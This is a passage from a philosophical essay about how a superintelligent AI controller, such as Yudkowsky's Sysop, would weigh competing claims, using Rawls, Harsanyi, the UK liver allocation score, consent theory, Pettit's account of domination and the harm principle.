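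Harsanyi (1953) gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. Such a person would choose the option with the highest average, which in the example is P, at about 8.3, compared with 7 for R and 5.3 for Q. His 1955 theorem does not need the imagined chooser. It assumes that each individual's preferences about risky prospects, and society's, meet the standard conditions of rational choice, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's preferences must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities, which are numbers that represent people's preferences. The theorem does not specify the weights, so making them equal requires a further appeal to impartiality.

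In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls did not let the chooser assume equal odds. People behind his *veil of ignorance* do not know how likely they are to end up in any position, and they are choosing permanent terms. He thought they would look first at how badly things could go, which in the example favours Q. The example only approximates his view, because he intended this principle for a society's main institutions, not single decisions, and measured people's positions by goods such as income and opportunity. He also gave basic liberties priority over this principle.

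Harsanyi (1975) replied that nobody could live by always trying to avoid the worst outcome. A New Yorker would have to turn down a wonderful job in Chicago and take a dreadful one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. But Rawls had recommended such caution only for a choice with unknown odds and very high stakes, not for everyday decisions. Sen and the economist John Weymark pointed out that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe people's preferences between risks and may not measure how well their lives go. If they don't, the theorem gives no reason to add up welfare.

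So a controller could not settle the matter just by being impartial. Harsanyi's rule and Rawls's are both impartial between A, B and C, but they differ in how much weight they give the worst-off person's claim relative to the others'.

### Drawing lots, getting there first and paying

Some methods, such as drawing lots, seem to let a controller settle conflicts without weighing claims. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) used lots to criticise Harsanyi. Suppose two people have equal claims to something indivisible, and giving it to either would be equally good. On Harsanyi's conditions, tossing a coin is no better than handing it to the first person. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better, because it gives the second person a chance.

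John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) presented a harder case. One man needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save the man or the five. He argued that no one person suffers five deaths, and that the coin gives all six an even chance of surviving.

But instead of tossing a coin, the controller could put all six names in a hat and meet the winner's need first, which also looks fair. If one of the five won, there would be enough left for the other four, so the five would have a five in six chance of living and the man a one in six chance. Whether his chance should be one in two or one in six depends on whether the numbers count, which was the original dispute.

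John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that a lottery can be a way of respecting people's claims. Fairness requires giving people a good in proportion to the strength of their claims to it. When the good is indivisible and the claims are equal, giving people equal chances is next best. On this view, a controller has to judge how strong the claims are before it draws lots. If it tossed a coin between a patient who would die without a drug and another who wanted it for a mild headache, it would be treating their claims as equal.

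*First possession* gives a disputed thing to whoever had it first. Much of the western United States allocates river water this way. In a drought, the holder of the oldest right takes a full share before holders of newer rights get anything. The rule is easy to apply and doesn't require estimates of anyone's welfare. But it ranks people by date, and someone has to define what counts as use. If only diverting water counts, the farmer may have the older right even though the villagers' ancestors fished there for centuries. First possession could also have given C the starting entitlement of 3, which was enough to move Nash's rule from R to Q.

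An auction bases the decision on what people will pay, and payments can sometimes make a conflict much smaller. Suppose that A could transfer welfare to the others one for one. The controller could choose P, and A could then give 5 to B and 3 to C, leaving A, B and C with 12, 8 and 5. Everyone would do at least as well as under Q or R. But A would do better still by giving nothing, so they would now disagree about whether A had to pay. Someone has to settle who owns the resource before the bidding starts, because A must buy B and C's agreement if they own it but can take P and pay nothing if A does.

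### Deciding without a common scale

Perhaps the controller could judge each conflict on its details, without a general rule. Jonathan Dancy defends this approach to ethics in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that moral judgement does not depend on principles, because a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another. Fun, for example, is usually a reason to do something, but enjoying cruelty makes the cruelty worse. Such a controller might pick Q when dividing food in a famine and P when awarding research grants.

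The controller would still rank people's claims in each case. If it treated similar cases alike, its decisions would also follow a pattern, even if nobody could write the pattern down. The argument assumes this consistency, so it doesn't cover a controller that treats similar cases differently. Such a controller would decide who gives way without following a rule, and might give two farmers in the same position different amounts of water for no reason.

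Isaiah Berlin's view of values raises a more serious problem. He thought that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict with no common measure for ranking them. Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*. If he was right, there may be no correct numbers to put in the table, and it may be possible to choose an option without judging it to be better.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) accepts that an AI can represent this by keeping an unranked set of options, none of which beats another on every value. But the AI can carry out only one of them. Spizzirri argues that it must then rely on a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. Eckersley lists further possibilities, including looking harder for an option that is clearly better and doing research to break the tie, but does not think any of them is ideal.

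Eckersley also proves that leaving one pair of options unranked does not always avoid a contradiction. Suppose that one principle requires Q to be at least as good as P, a second requires R to be at least as good as Q, and a third requires P to be better than R. No ranking can satisfy all three. If the AI leaves only P and R unranked, the first two principles still imply that R is at least as good as P, so it has to leave at least two of the three pairs unranked. An AI with many principles may therefore have many options it cannot rank, and a controller would have to act in those cases too.

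Berlin's view weakens the claim that settling conflicts means weighing claims. A controller that tosses a coin between incomparable options hasn't weighed them. But if it always chose liberty over equality, people who cared more about equality would lose every time, and it would make little difference to them whether the controller considered the two values comparable.

The premise also fails for a controller that, like the paperclip machine, gives people's interests no weight. It might consistently give the most to whoever could cause it the most trouble, and consider people's interests only as something to manage. The premise therefore needs the condition that the controller gives weight to people's interests for their own sake. If it also settles conflicts between those interests consistently, it follows a rule that weighs people's claims, although the rule may treat some claims as equal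 or incomparable. Anyone who wants a benevolent controller already accepts this condition.

### A rule without moral beliefs

A machine could follow such a rule without believing that it was right, or without having any beliefs at all. Calling the rule the machine's morality might seem odd in that case, since the name wouldn't describe the machine's mind, but it would fit the functional sense of "morality", which concerns the rule's effects on people. For example, a clerk who hands out famine relief strictly by family size puts large families first even if he has no view on whether that is right, and people who live alone can object to the rule whatever he believes.

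The UK has used a rule of this sort for donor livers since 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers previously went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by need. Planners considered three ways to rank patients: by *need*, how soon a patient would die without a transplant; by *utility*, how long the patient would live with one; and by *benefit*, the difference between the two. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a simulation found that ranking by benefit would reduce deaths on the waiting list and maximise the years of life gained. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that most countries have traditionally ranked patients by need.

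The Transplant Benefit Score applies the benefit rule. For most patients on the national list, a computer uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate the chance of being alive on each future day, both with the transplant and without it. Plotting these chances over time gives two survival curves. NHS Blood and Transplant's *national liver offering roadshow presentation* defines the score as the difference between the areas under the two curves over five years. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive at time *t* with the transplant and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without it, then

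score = ∫ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 5 years.

This is the extra time the patient can expect to live within the next five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The five-year limit affects who comes first. For example, a woman of 30 might live for three years without a transplant and forty with one, while a man of 65 might live for one year without it and twelve with it. She would gain 37 years and he would gain 11, but within the five-year limit she gains only two years and he gains four, so he gets the liver.

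A patient group warned of this in 2015, before the scheme began. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the group's objection that the cap underestimates what younger people gain in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* They also quote the reason for the cap, that data for five years were readily available and data for longer periods were not. The cap had much the same effect as a belief that a year of life counts for less if it comes later, though nobody needed to hold that belief.

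A peer-reviewed study by Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), cited in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), measured the effect. It used records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit between 2002 and 2023, with representative synthetic data for the score's other inputs. Patients aged 60 or over were about as ill as those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Predicted survival with a transplant was roughly 1,600 days for both groups, close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826.

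Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer when they were not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to expect one. Attia and colleagues cautioned that the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the score's predictions inaccurate. Their results also come from modelled patients, not from a count of who received livers.

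Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had made a stronger accusation, telling the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. A spokesperson for NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, answered that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three financial years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures, which Narayanan and colleagues added to their article, show that Trivedi's claim was too strong, but they don't include how many younger patients were waiting or for how long, so we can't tell from them whether those patients had a fair chance. Better evidence for the scheme comes from Attia and colleagues, who reported that short-term deaths on the waiting list had fallen since it began and that death rates had become equal across age groups.

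People can accept all of these figures and still disagree about the rule. Someone who thinks a liver should go to whoever will die soonest may be content with the present order, while someone who wants to maximise years of life should want a longer limit. PSC Support and six other patient organisations asked for more weight on the years beyond the fifth, but they also wanted the score to count quality of life on the waiting list. One patient who had waited more than three years described the time as existing, not living.

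The scheme also had a different kind of fault, a mistaken prediction. Its score treated patients with cancer as likely to survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so for three years cancer patients rarely got livers through the scheme. Its managers corrected this in 2022. More accurate data could reveal such a mistake, and more data could also extend the five-year limit, but data could not determine whether saving the person closest to death matters more than saving the most years.

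A BMJ blog post argues that allocation algorithms are useful partly because people have to state their values and decide how much weight to give each. The liver score shows that a value can go unstated when it enters through a technical decision.

Heart transplants show how much the order of priority depends on choice. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that children in the UK used to come behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long. After doctors and families objected, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts.

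### A six-billionth of the Solar System

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined an allocation rule on a much larger scale. The Sysop would offer everyone then alive a choice between staying on Earth and becoming an uploaded mind with a six-billionth of the Solar System. It would make this division once and would not redo it for people born later.

Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from multiplying themselves into poverty. Suppose ten people have equal shares and one of them makes ten copies of himself. If the controller divided everything again among the twenty, he and his copies would hold eleven shares out of twenty, or 55%, and everyone else's share would fall from 10% to 5%. Under Yudkowsky's rule, anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it, out of their own share, at least one "Minimum Living Space", the amount of matter needed to run at full speed into the distant future.

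In his message to Robert Bradbury, Yudkowsky suggested that this amount might become the basic unit of currency. He also thought that creating someone with an urge to reproduce and only one unit to live on would probably be child abuse. Such a person might need a thousand units, or perhaps a thousandth of the parent's resources.

The scheme is a sensible answer to runaway copying, but it ranks people's claims at every step. It puts a child's need for a minimum before a parent's wish to have the child, so a person with nothing to spare cannot become a parent. It also puts people alive on the day of the division before everyone born later. Yudkowsky estimates that each of them would own billions of units, while a child born an hour later might start with one. Egalitarians could object to that gap, and Gordon Worley, who wanted to own whatever his nanobots built, could object to the equal division.

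Yudkowsky also thought it would be fair to leave Earth to the people who stayed behind, if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass. Earth's share is about three millionths, because almost all of the mass is in the Sun, so about 18,000 people out of six billion would have to stay. Without the Sun, Earth's share is about 0.2%, and about 13 million would have to stay. The seemingly technical choice of whether to count the Sun therefore determines whose claims to Earth succeed.

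Yudkowsky left such rules to the AI, but he described its choice between a Sysop and many separate societies as a consequence of "moral primitives plus facts". Its allocation rule would have to follow from both as well. The facts would include how much matter there was and how fast people were copying themselves. To conclude from these that the living should get equal shares and everyone else a minimum, the AI would need moral primitives for ranking their claims.

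## When a rule counts as imposed

An allocation rule can bind people who agreed to it, as an arbitration code does, or people who never had a say in it. A rule is *imposed* on someone if it determines what they may do whether or not they accept it. Imposing a rule isn't wrong by definition, since whoever imposes it may have a good enough reason and the standing to do so. A ban on murder, for example, is imposed on would-be murderers, and hardly anyone objects to it on that ground.

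Imposing conduct is different from imposing beliefs or shaping character. If the controller closes a sluice, it determines what the farmer does without changing his opinions. If it filters what he reads until he thinks equal shares are fair, it imposes a belief. If it alters his brain to stop him wanting more than his share, it changes his character. Lazar draws a similar line between power over people's options and power over their beliefs and desires.

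John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that rulers cannot force anyone to believe, because people can't change their beliefs at will, even to avoid punishment. The clergyman Jonas Proast replied that force can still make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. Both men had fines and prisons in mind. An AI that chose everything the farmer read could change his beliefs without threatening him, so he could not rely on the limits of force to protect him.

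Governments already have crude ways to shape character. Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) mentions drugs that suppress sex offenders' urges and a study suggesting that one drug reduces implicit racism. Rich thinks it far-fetched, though possible in theory, that a government would put such drugs in the water supply.

Control over conduct can also change beliefs without anyone intending it. Rich suggests that once technology has made a crime impossible, people may come to see it as "not done" and press others to agree. Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, hopes for the same effect but warns that it needs more research and that the opposite might happen. For example, if a device limited drivers' speed on some roads, they might stop restraining themselves and drive faster on the others.

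### Leitl's objection to absolute enforcement

Eugen Leitl objected more to how an AI might enforce rules than to the rules themselves. On 8 June 2002, he wrote that the good thing about people enforcing a consensus is that none of them is omnipotent. The next day, he called absolute control and absolute enforcement "intrinsically evil", whatever the nature of the deity in charge. He also thought that a consensus among people can adapt, while an iron fist that enforces a fixed one leads to stagnation.

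Leitl pictured the controller as a device that closes off some of the directions a person's behaviour could take. A *hard* block physically stops the act. In a *soft* block, the controller forecasts what the person is about to do and adjusts their planning, so that even the thought of the crime disappears. Leitl said the difference didn't matter at this level of description.

Yudkowsky thought hard blocks were fine and soft ones "entirely evil". He saw no moral difference between giving someone an error message when they point a gun and threatening them with life in prison, except that the threat works less well and causes more fear and pain. He also asked why, if societies already outlaw slavery and enforce the ban imperfectly, it would become evil to enforce the ban completely.

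This is a good reply to what Leitl wrote. If absolute enforcement is evil whatever the rule, making slavery impossible is evil, and it's hard to say whom that would wrong. But Leitl could fall back on a narrower claim, that nobody should have the power to enforce rules absolutely, because anyone who could make slavery impossible could also make it inescapable. This claim fits his remark about omnipotence better, and the slavery example doesn't refute it.

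On stagnation, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would learn how people revise their conclusions, rather than a fixed list of conclusions from its programmers, so its rules could keep improving. He also believed he would have more choices inside a Friendly singleton than society and physics allow him now, though he offered this only as his personal evaluation.

Leitl supported some use of force, since he wanted police to track down anyone who built a runaway AI. But police can fail, and he seems to have objected to force that could not fail more than to harm. He accepted that people who refused to become uploaded minds might end up as "godfood" for those who did, and pointed out that this would involve no iron fist. Someone who cares mainly about what happens to people will find these priorities strange.

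### Whether a controller is like a law of physics

Yudkowsky also asked Leitl whether the laws of physics are evil, since they constrain everyone absolutely. Six months earlier, he had argued that the motives of a superintelligence with no wish to boss people around could be as solid and impartial as physical law. He said it would take no interest in anyone's secret late-night meetings with lovers, as if they were happening beyond the reach of light from the Solar System.

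In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin explained that physical limits are not normally a form of coercion, because coercion requires other people to interfere deliberately. Nobody is coercing someone who can't jump ten feet into the air, for example. But a controller chooses its rules, just as somebody chooses where to put a locked gate, so people can ask the controller to justify them.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports this distinction. He imagined that the first Friendly superintelligence might quietly adjust the laws of physics so that nobody could hurt anyone without their consent. People born later could not tell the new laws from the old ones. But suppose the new laws instead prevented women from owning land. Women would have a complaint against whoever made the change, even with no mind watching them and no police force. The rule would be an imposition because someone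 chose it for them, whatever mechanism kept it in force.

The comparison with gravity shows that a constraint isn't evil merely because nobody can break it, but a constraint someone chose may still need more justification than gravity does.

### Prevention instead of punishment

The law already uses both prevention and punishment. Cheng imagines a post office that collects letters in open wicker baskets. A legislature could raise the penalty for stealing mail and send officers to watch the baskets, which he calls regulating by *fiat*. Or it could require steel boxes, which he calls *structure*. Rich calls the extreme case an *impossibility structure*, a government mandate that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, not only for people with a conviction. He says such a mandate is about what people "can't" do, while ordinary law is about what they "shouldn't" do. His main example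 is a system to prevent drunk driving that the US government and carmakers were then developing.

Prevention has large advantages over punishment. The victim is unharmed, nobody goes to prison, and the police have no reason to stop innocent people while they look for a culprit. Racial bias can't affect whom prosecutors charge, because they have nobody to charge. Punishment also deters people poorly when they expect to get away with a crime. Cheng cites research in which a 50% chance of punishment had some effect and a 10% chance had almost none.

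Some people still object. In the 1970s, US regulators briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped them from being driven unless the occupants wore seat belts. After a public outcry over "Big Brotherism", Congress took away the regulators' power to require it. Drivers could see what the device was doing and had a legislature that could overrule the regulators. Cheng concedes that people may not notice other structures at all, which makes opposition harder to organise. He proposes making such laws more transparent and letting the public help design them.

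Even a transparent structure removes the option of disobeying. In *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2020), the German legal scholar Timo Rademacher argued that as enforcement becomes nearly perfect, democracies have to decide where to preserve a freedom to disobey. Cheng calls the loss of this freedom the most fundamental liberty-based objection, because careful design can't remove it. He replies that using more structure would require democratic values to shift towards the welfare of the community, and that the present freedom has its own problems, such as arbitrary policing.

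Disobedience can also help reform a law. In June 1961, the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, largely because the state hardly ever enforced it. That November, Estelle Griswold and the doctor Lee Buxton opened a clinic in New Haven that gave married couples contraceptives, and the police arrested Griswold and Buxton. Their convictions gave the Court a case it could decide, and in 1965 it struck down the ban. If Connecticut had made contraception impossible, the two could not have brought that case.

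A controller could replace this route by letting anyone whose act it refused appeal to an independent body. The refusal would be the test case, so nobody would have to risk prison. But disobedience also provides evidence, because when people break a bad rule and nothing terrible happens, their neighbours can see that the rule was unnecessary. If nobody can break the rule, its supporters can keep predicting disaster without anyone finding out whether they are right. For the AI's rules to keep improving, as Yudkowsky hopes, there must be another source of evidence, such as letting one region try life without the rule.

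### Whether people can still choose to do right

Prevention may also affect people's moral lives. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term *technological management* for making undesired behaviour technically impossible instead of penalising it. He worries that a community whose members try to do the right thing for the right reason would lose something important if they could not do wrong. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo", whose keepers might be so skilful that nobody noticed the fences. They also point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies stopped people from keeping slaves or putting children to work in factories.

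A person can act well even if they could not have acted badly. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes someone who decides to do something for his own reasons, without knowing that another man would have made him do it if he had wavered. The other man never steps in, so he makes no difference to what happens, and Frankfurt thinks the first man is fully responsible. Similarly, a farmer who leaves the villagers their water because he cares about them deserves credit, even though the controller would have stopped him from taking more.

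However, the villagers may never find out that he cares. Since nobody can take more than their share, an honest farmer and a greedy one will behave the same way, so neighbours may find it harder to build trust. That is a real loss, but it has to be weighed against what victims suffer. A murder may give others a chance to show restraint or remorse, but the victim gains nothing from it.

Cheng gives a different reply to people who want the law to improve character. He says that structure only reduces the number of offenders, and the state can still blame and punish those who get round it, such as a thief who robs a steel mailbox with a blowtorch. This reply works for legislatures, whose structures always leave some gaps, but a controller with complete direct control would leave nobody to punish, unless it punished people for trying.

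According to Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich would accept perfect prevention for *strict-liability* offences, which people can commit without intending to do anything wrong. He rejects it for most other offences because it threatens people's freedom to think, even about crime. He does not claim that anyone has a right to commit crimes.

His line complicates Yudkowsky's distinction between hard and soft blocks. Taking an umbrella from a stand is theft if you know it belongs to someone else and a mistake if you think it is yours. To impose a hard block on theft alone, an AI would need to know what you were thinking, even if it never changed your thoughts. Yudkowsky condemned the AI that adjusts people's plans, but his rule against shooting anyone "who didn't ask to be shot at" depends on what the other person wants.

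### A million acts

Mistakes matter more when a system checks everything people do. Suppose the governed attempt 1,000,000 acts in a day, of which 100 are wrongful. The controller blocks all 100, but it also wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 innocent acts. About ten out of every eleven acts it blocks are then innocent. To bring that share down to half, it would have to cut its rate of wrongful blocking to about 0.01%.

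This doesn't prove that the controller should stop. If each wrongful act would do an amount of harm *H*, and each false refusal costs *h*, then blocking does more good than harm when

100*H* > 1,000*h*,

which means that *H* has to be more than ten times *h*. If the wrongful acts are murders and the innocent person only has to wait a minute, the controller passes easily. If the wrongful acts are insults and it also silences a thousand honest criticisms, it probably fails. The comparison with punishment is closer. If the threat of prison would have deterred 60 of the 100 wrongdoers anyway, the controller prevents only 40 more, and *H* has to be more than 25 times *h*. This leaves out the costs of punishment itself, which would favour the controller.

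The same people might also get most of the refusals. An AI that judged acts by how closely they resembled past crimes would stop people with unusual habits more often. If all the refusals went to a hundred people, each would be refused ten times a day.

A court can also consider circumstances that nobody foresaw. Suppose a woman drives drunk to escape a wildfire. She breaks the law, but a court can later decide that she had no reasonable alternative. If her car is designed not to start for drunk drivers, the right decision has to be made while the fire is approaching. An appeal to the controller would help only if it were decided in time, and some existing systems don't offer one. Lazar observes that chatbots and image generators apply ambiguous terms of service automatically, and that users whose requests they refuse have no recourse.

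### Whether consent removes the imposition

The controller might avoid imposing its rules if the governed agreed to them. In small cases, *actual consent* can be enough. Some gamblers, for example, ask a casino to turn them away in future. If one of them changes his mind and tries to enter, the staff stop him against his present wishes, but he gave them the authority to do it. A controller would need the same kind of agreement from everyone, including people who distrusted it and children as they grew up.

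The agreement would also have to make a difference to whether the rules bind people. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke describes a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He stays willingly, unaware that he can't leave. If the controller meant to enforce its rules even on people who refused to sign, those who signed might welcome the rules, but they would be in much the same position as Locke's man, because the rules would have bound them anyway.

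Governments rarely ask for actual consent, so Locke turned to *tacit consent*. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who benefits from a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, thereby agrees to obey its laws while there. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about staying. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man accepts the captain's authority. The Sysop would have gone with anyone who left, so staying would have been even weaker evidence of consent.

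*Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Rawls argued that a society governed by the principles people would choose behind his veil of ignorance is as close to voluntary as a society can be, even though nobody chooses to be born into it. A controller could make a similar claim about its rules without asking anyone for their actual consent.

Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I didn't know its value. On Tuesday I find out that it is valuable. It would not be fair to make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin thought Rawls's imagined choice could still be useful, because the reasons people would have for choosing a principle may be good arguments that it is fair.

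Hypothetical consent matters more when the person can't be asked. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would want the operation, but if the patient wakes up and refuses further treatment, that refusal takes priority. A controller could ask almost everyone it governs. If the farmer says no, he has not consented to the division, though the fact that he would have agreed to it behind the veil of ignorance may show that it is fair.

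### Kind masters and useful authorities

Philip Pettit thinks that even a ruler who never interferes can take away people's freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines *domination* as being subject to someone's power to interfere in your choices at will. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only as long as his master allows it. On this view, a controller that never used its veto could still dominate everyone. Pettit's remedy is a set of checks that force those in power to follow the interests of the people affected, including ways for those people to contest decisions.

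Yudkowsky's comparison of motives with physical law offers a possible reply. A human master may change his mind, but nobody would need to fear that an AI with fixed motives would do so. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make a related argument against Pettit: power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference likely. They would say that a one-in-a-billion chance of interference reduces freedom only very slightly.

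That reply is convincing about fear, but the governed would still have no control over the AI. Their safety would depend on how it happened to be made, and if they thought one of its rules was wrong, they could only try to persuade it. The reply also assumes that they have good evidence about the AI's motives. Someone who doubted that evidence would have a reason to want outside checks, even if they thought freedom depended only on the chance of interference.

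Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, reaches a conclusion close to Pettit's without using Pettit's idea of freedom. Lazar defines liberty as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, not as the absence of any power to interfere. He also values equality between people and their ability to govern themselves together. He argues that power over others is in tension with all three values, even when its aims are good, so the right people must hold it and they must follow legitimate procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether the power meets these standards. They can't do this if the system is secret or too complex for anyone to explain to them, so even a benevolent controller would fail if nobody could understand it.

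Raz thought that every legal system claims authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that the normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that they will do better at what they already have reason to do if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgement. Suppose the farmer accepts that he should leave enough water for the fish. On his own he gets the amount right in six years out of ten, and with the controller's figures he would get it right in nine. He then has good reason to treat those figures as binding rather than work out the amount himself each time.

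On this account, authority varies with the person and the subject. Raz suggests that someone who has lived beside a river all his life may not be subject to the government's authority over its conservation, because he knows more about it than the government does. Raz also thought that on some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example, however good the controller is at matching couples.

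A superintelligent AI might pass Raz's test on many subjects, but its intelligence wouldn't guarantee that. Anders Sandberg, writing about the Sysop in August 2001, argued that enlightened despots fail because they need accurate information about everyone's preferences. An AI that tried to collect this information would have to process about as much information as the rest of society. As society grew more complex, the AI would have to grow with it, until most of society's resources went into monitoring.

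Stephen Darwall raised a different objection to Raz, that being a reliable guide doesn't give anyone the right to be obeyed. Someone might eat better by following a dietician's orders, but doesn't wrong her by having a second dessert. The farmer's case is harder, because he would wrong the villagers if he ignored the figures and their fish died, but his duty would be to them, not to the controller. Raz's test also concerns directives that people can follow or ignore. It may explain why the farmer should heed the controller's figures, but the controller needs a further justification for closing the sluice and leaving him no choice.

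A controller could pass Raz's test and still dominate people in Pettit's sense. A patient may have every reason to follow a good doctor's instructions and still object to being owned by the doctor, or want the right to change doctors. The governed might follow most of the controller's rules while keeping the power to overrule it, perhaps by a two-thirds vote. But as Yudkowsky told Leitl, even two-thirds of all the sentient beings on Earth could make a moral mistake, or lack the right to enforce their view on the rest. If the farmers far outnumbered the villagers, such a vote could leave the villagers without water.

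## Whether the controller can confine itself to preventing harm

A controller could try to stay out of most disputes about values by only stopping people from harming each other. The philosopher John Stuart Mill defended a similar limit on society's power in *On Liberty* (1859). His *harm principle* lets society interfere with an adult against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. A controller that followed this principle would stop a man from poisoning his neighbour but not from drinking himself to death.

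Later philosophers made the idea more precise. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. A baker who loses customers to a better baker suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. A surgeon and a knife attacker both cut into someone's body, but the surgeon's patient agreed to it.

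In August 2001, Atkins described life under the Sysop in much the same way. Some people might form governments inside it and others keep to themselves. Everyone would be absolutely free, except that they could not "mess with anyone who doesn't want to be messed with". A list member who called himself Reason objected that the Sysop would have to coerce anyone who tried to dismantle it and set up a society without freedom. Atkins replied that the only coercion came from the attempt to coerce others, and asked whether being able to do that mattered. He added that people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the Friendliest thing to do.

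Atkins's reply answers a would-be slave owner well, but it doesn't help when each side thinks the other is messing with it, as the farmer and the fishing village may. Before a controller can apply the rule, it has to decide what counts as harm and as valid consent, who owns what, and whom the rule protects.

### The confectioner and the doctor

In the English case of *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), a London confectioner had used two large mortars in his kitchen for decades, one of them for more than 60 years. Eight years after moving in next door, a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and found he couldn't work there because of the noise. The court sided with the doctor. But a rule that neither man may affect the other without consent would forbid both the confectioner's pounding and the doctor's demand for silence.

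The economist Ronald Coase used this case to argue that harm has two sides. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) complained that people usually ask how to restrain A from harming B, forgetting that this harms A, when they should ask which harm is more serious. If pollution kills the fish in a stream, the fish may be worth more or less than what the polluter produces. Earlier economists had mostly followed Arthur Pigou, who wanted polluters to pay. Pigou implicitly assumed that the other party had a right to be free from the pollution, whereas Coase thought it might be unclear who had which right (Essential Scholars, 2023).

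Coase also showed that if bargaining costs nothing, the answer affects who bears the cost of the harm but not how much of the harmful activity takes place. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he pays that $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, which he forgoes by keeping it. Either way, the rancher will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs, so the herd will be the same size under both rules.

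But how well off each man is depends on the rule. If the steer earns $5, the rancher gains $2 when he is liable for the farmer's $3 loss and $5 when the farmer bears it. A controller could leave the size of the herd to them, but it would first have to decide who is liable.

The river is harder, because the starting rights could also determine whether it is polluted, even if everyone's beliefs stay the same. Villagers who hold the river sacred may refuse any sum the farmer offers to pollute it if they have a right to keep it clean. If the farmer instead has the right to pollute, they can offer him only what they own, which may not be enough to stop him.

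Coase's point sounds absurd when applied to violent crime. Stopping a mugger sets back his interests, but hardly anyone thinks his loss should be weighed against his victim's. Feinberg's definition explains why. The mugger had no right to the wallet, so stopping him doesn't wrong him. The harm principle therefore depends on an earlier decision about who has which rights. People mostly agree about wallets and bodies, but not about noise, river water or the matter in the Solar System.

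One rule gives each unowned thing to whoever uses it first. Kinsella (2003) defends this rule in *A Libertarian Theory of Contract*, arguing that it lets everyone else avoid conflict by staying outside the owner's borders. The controller could use it to determine who owned the kitchen and who owned the consulting room, but not whether the doctor's ownership included quiet. The rule would also conflict with Yudkowsky's equal division of the Solar System. Someone who built on more than a six-billionth of it would be trespassing under Yudkowsky's rule, but under Kinsella's they would own the extra, and anyone who took it from them would be trespassing.

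Risk adds another difficulty. Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. Suppose each car journey has a one in ten million chance of killing a bystander, and people make a billion journeys a day. About 100 bystanders will die each day without having agreed to the risk. A controller that counted every such risk as harm would have to ban driving, and one that allowed driving would have to decide how much risk drivers may impose on others for their own convenience.

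### Agreements that nobody can undo

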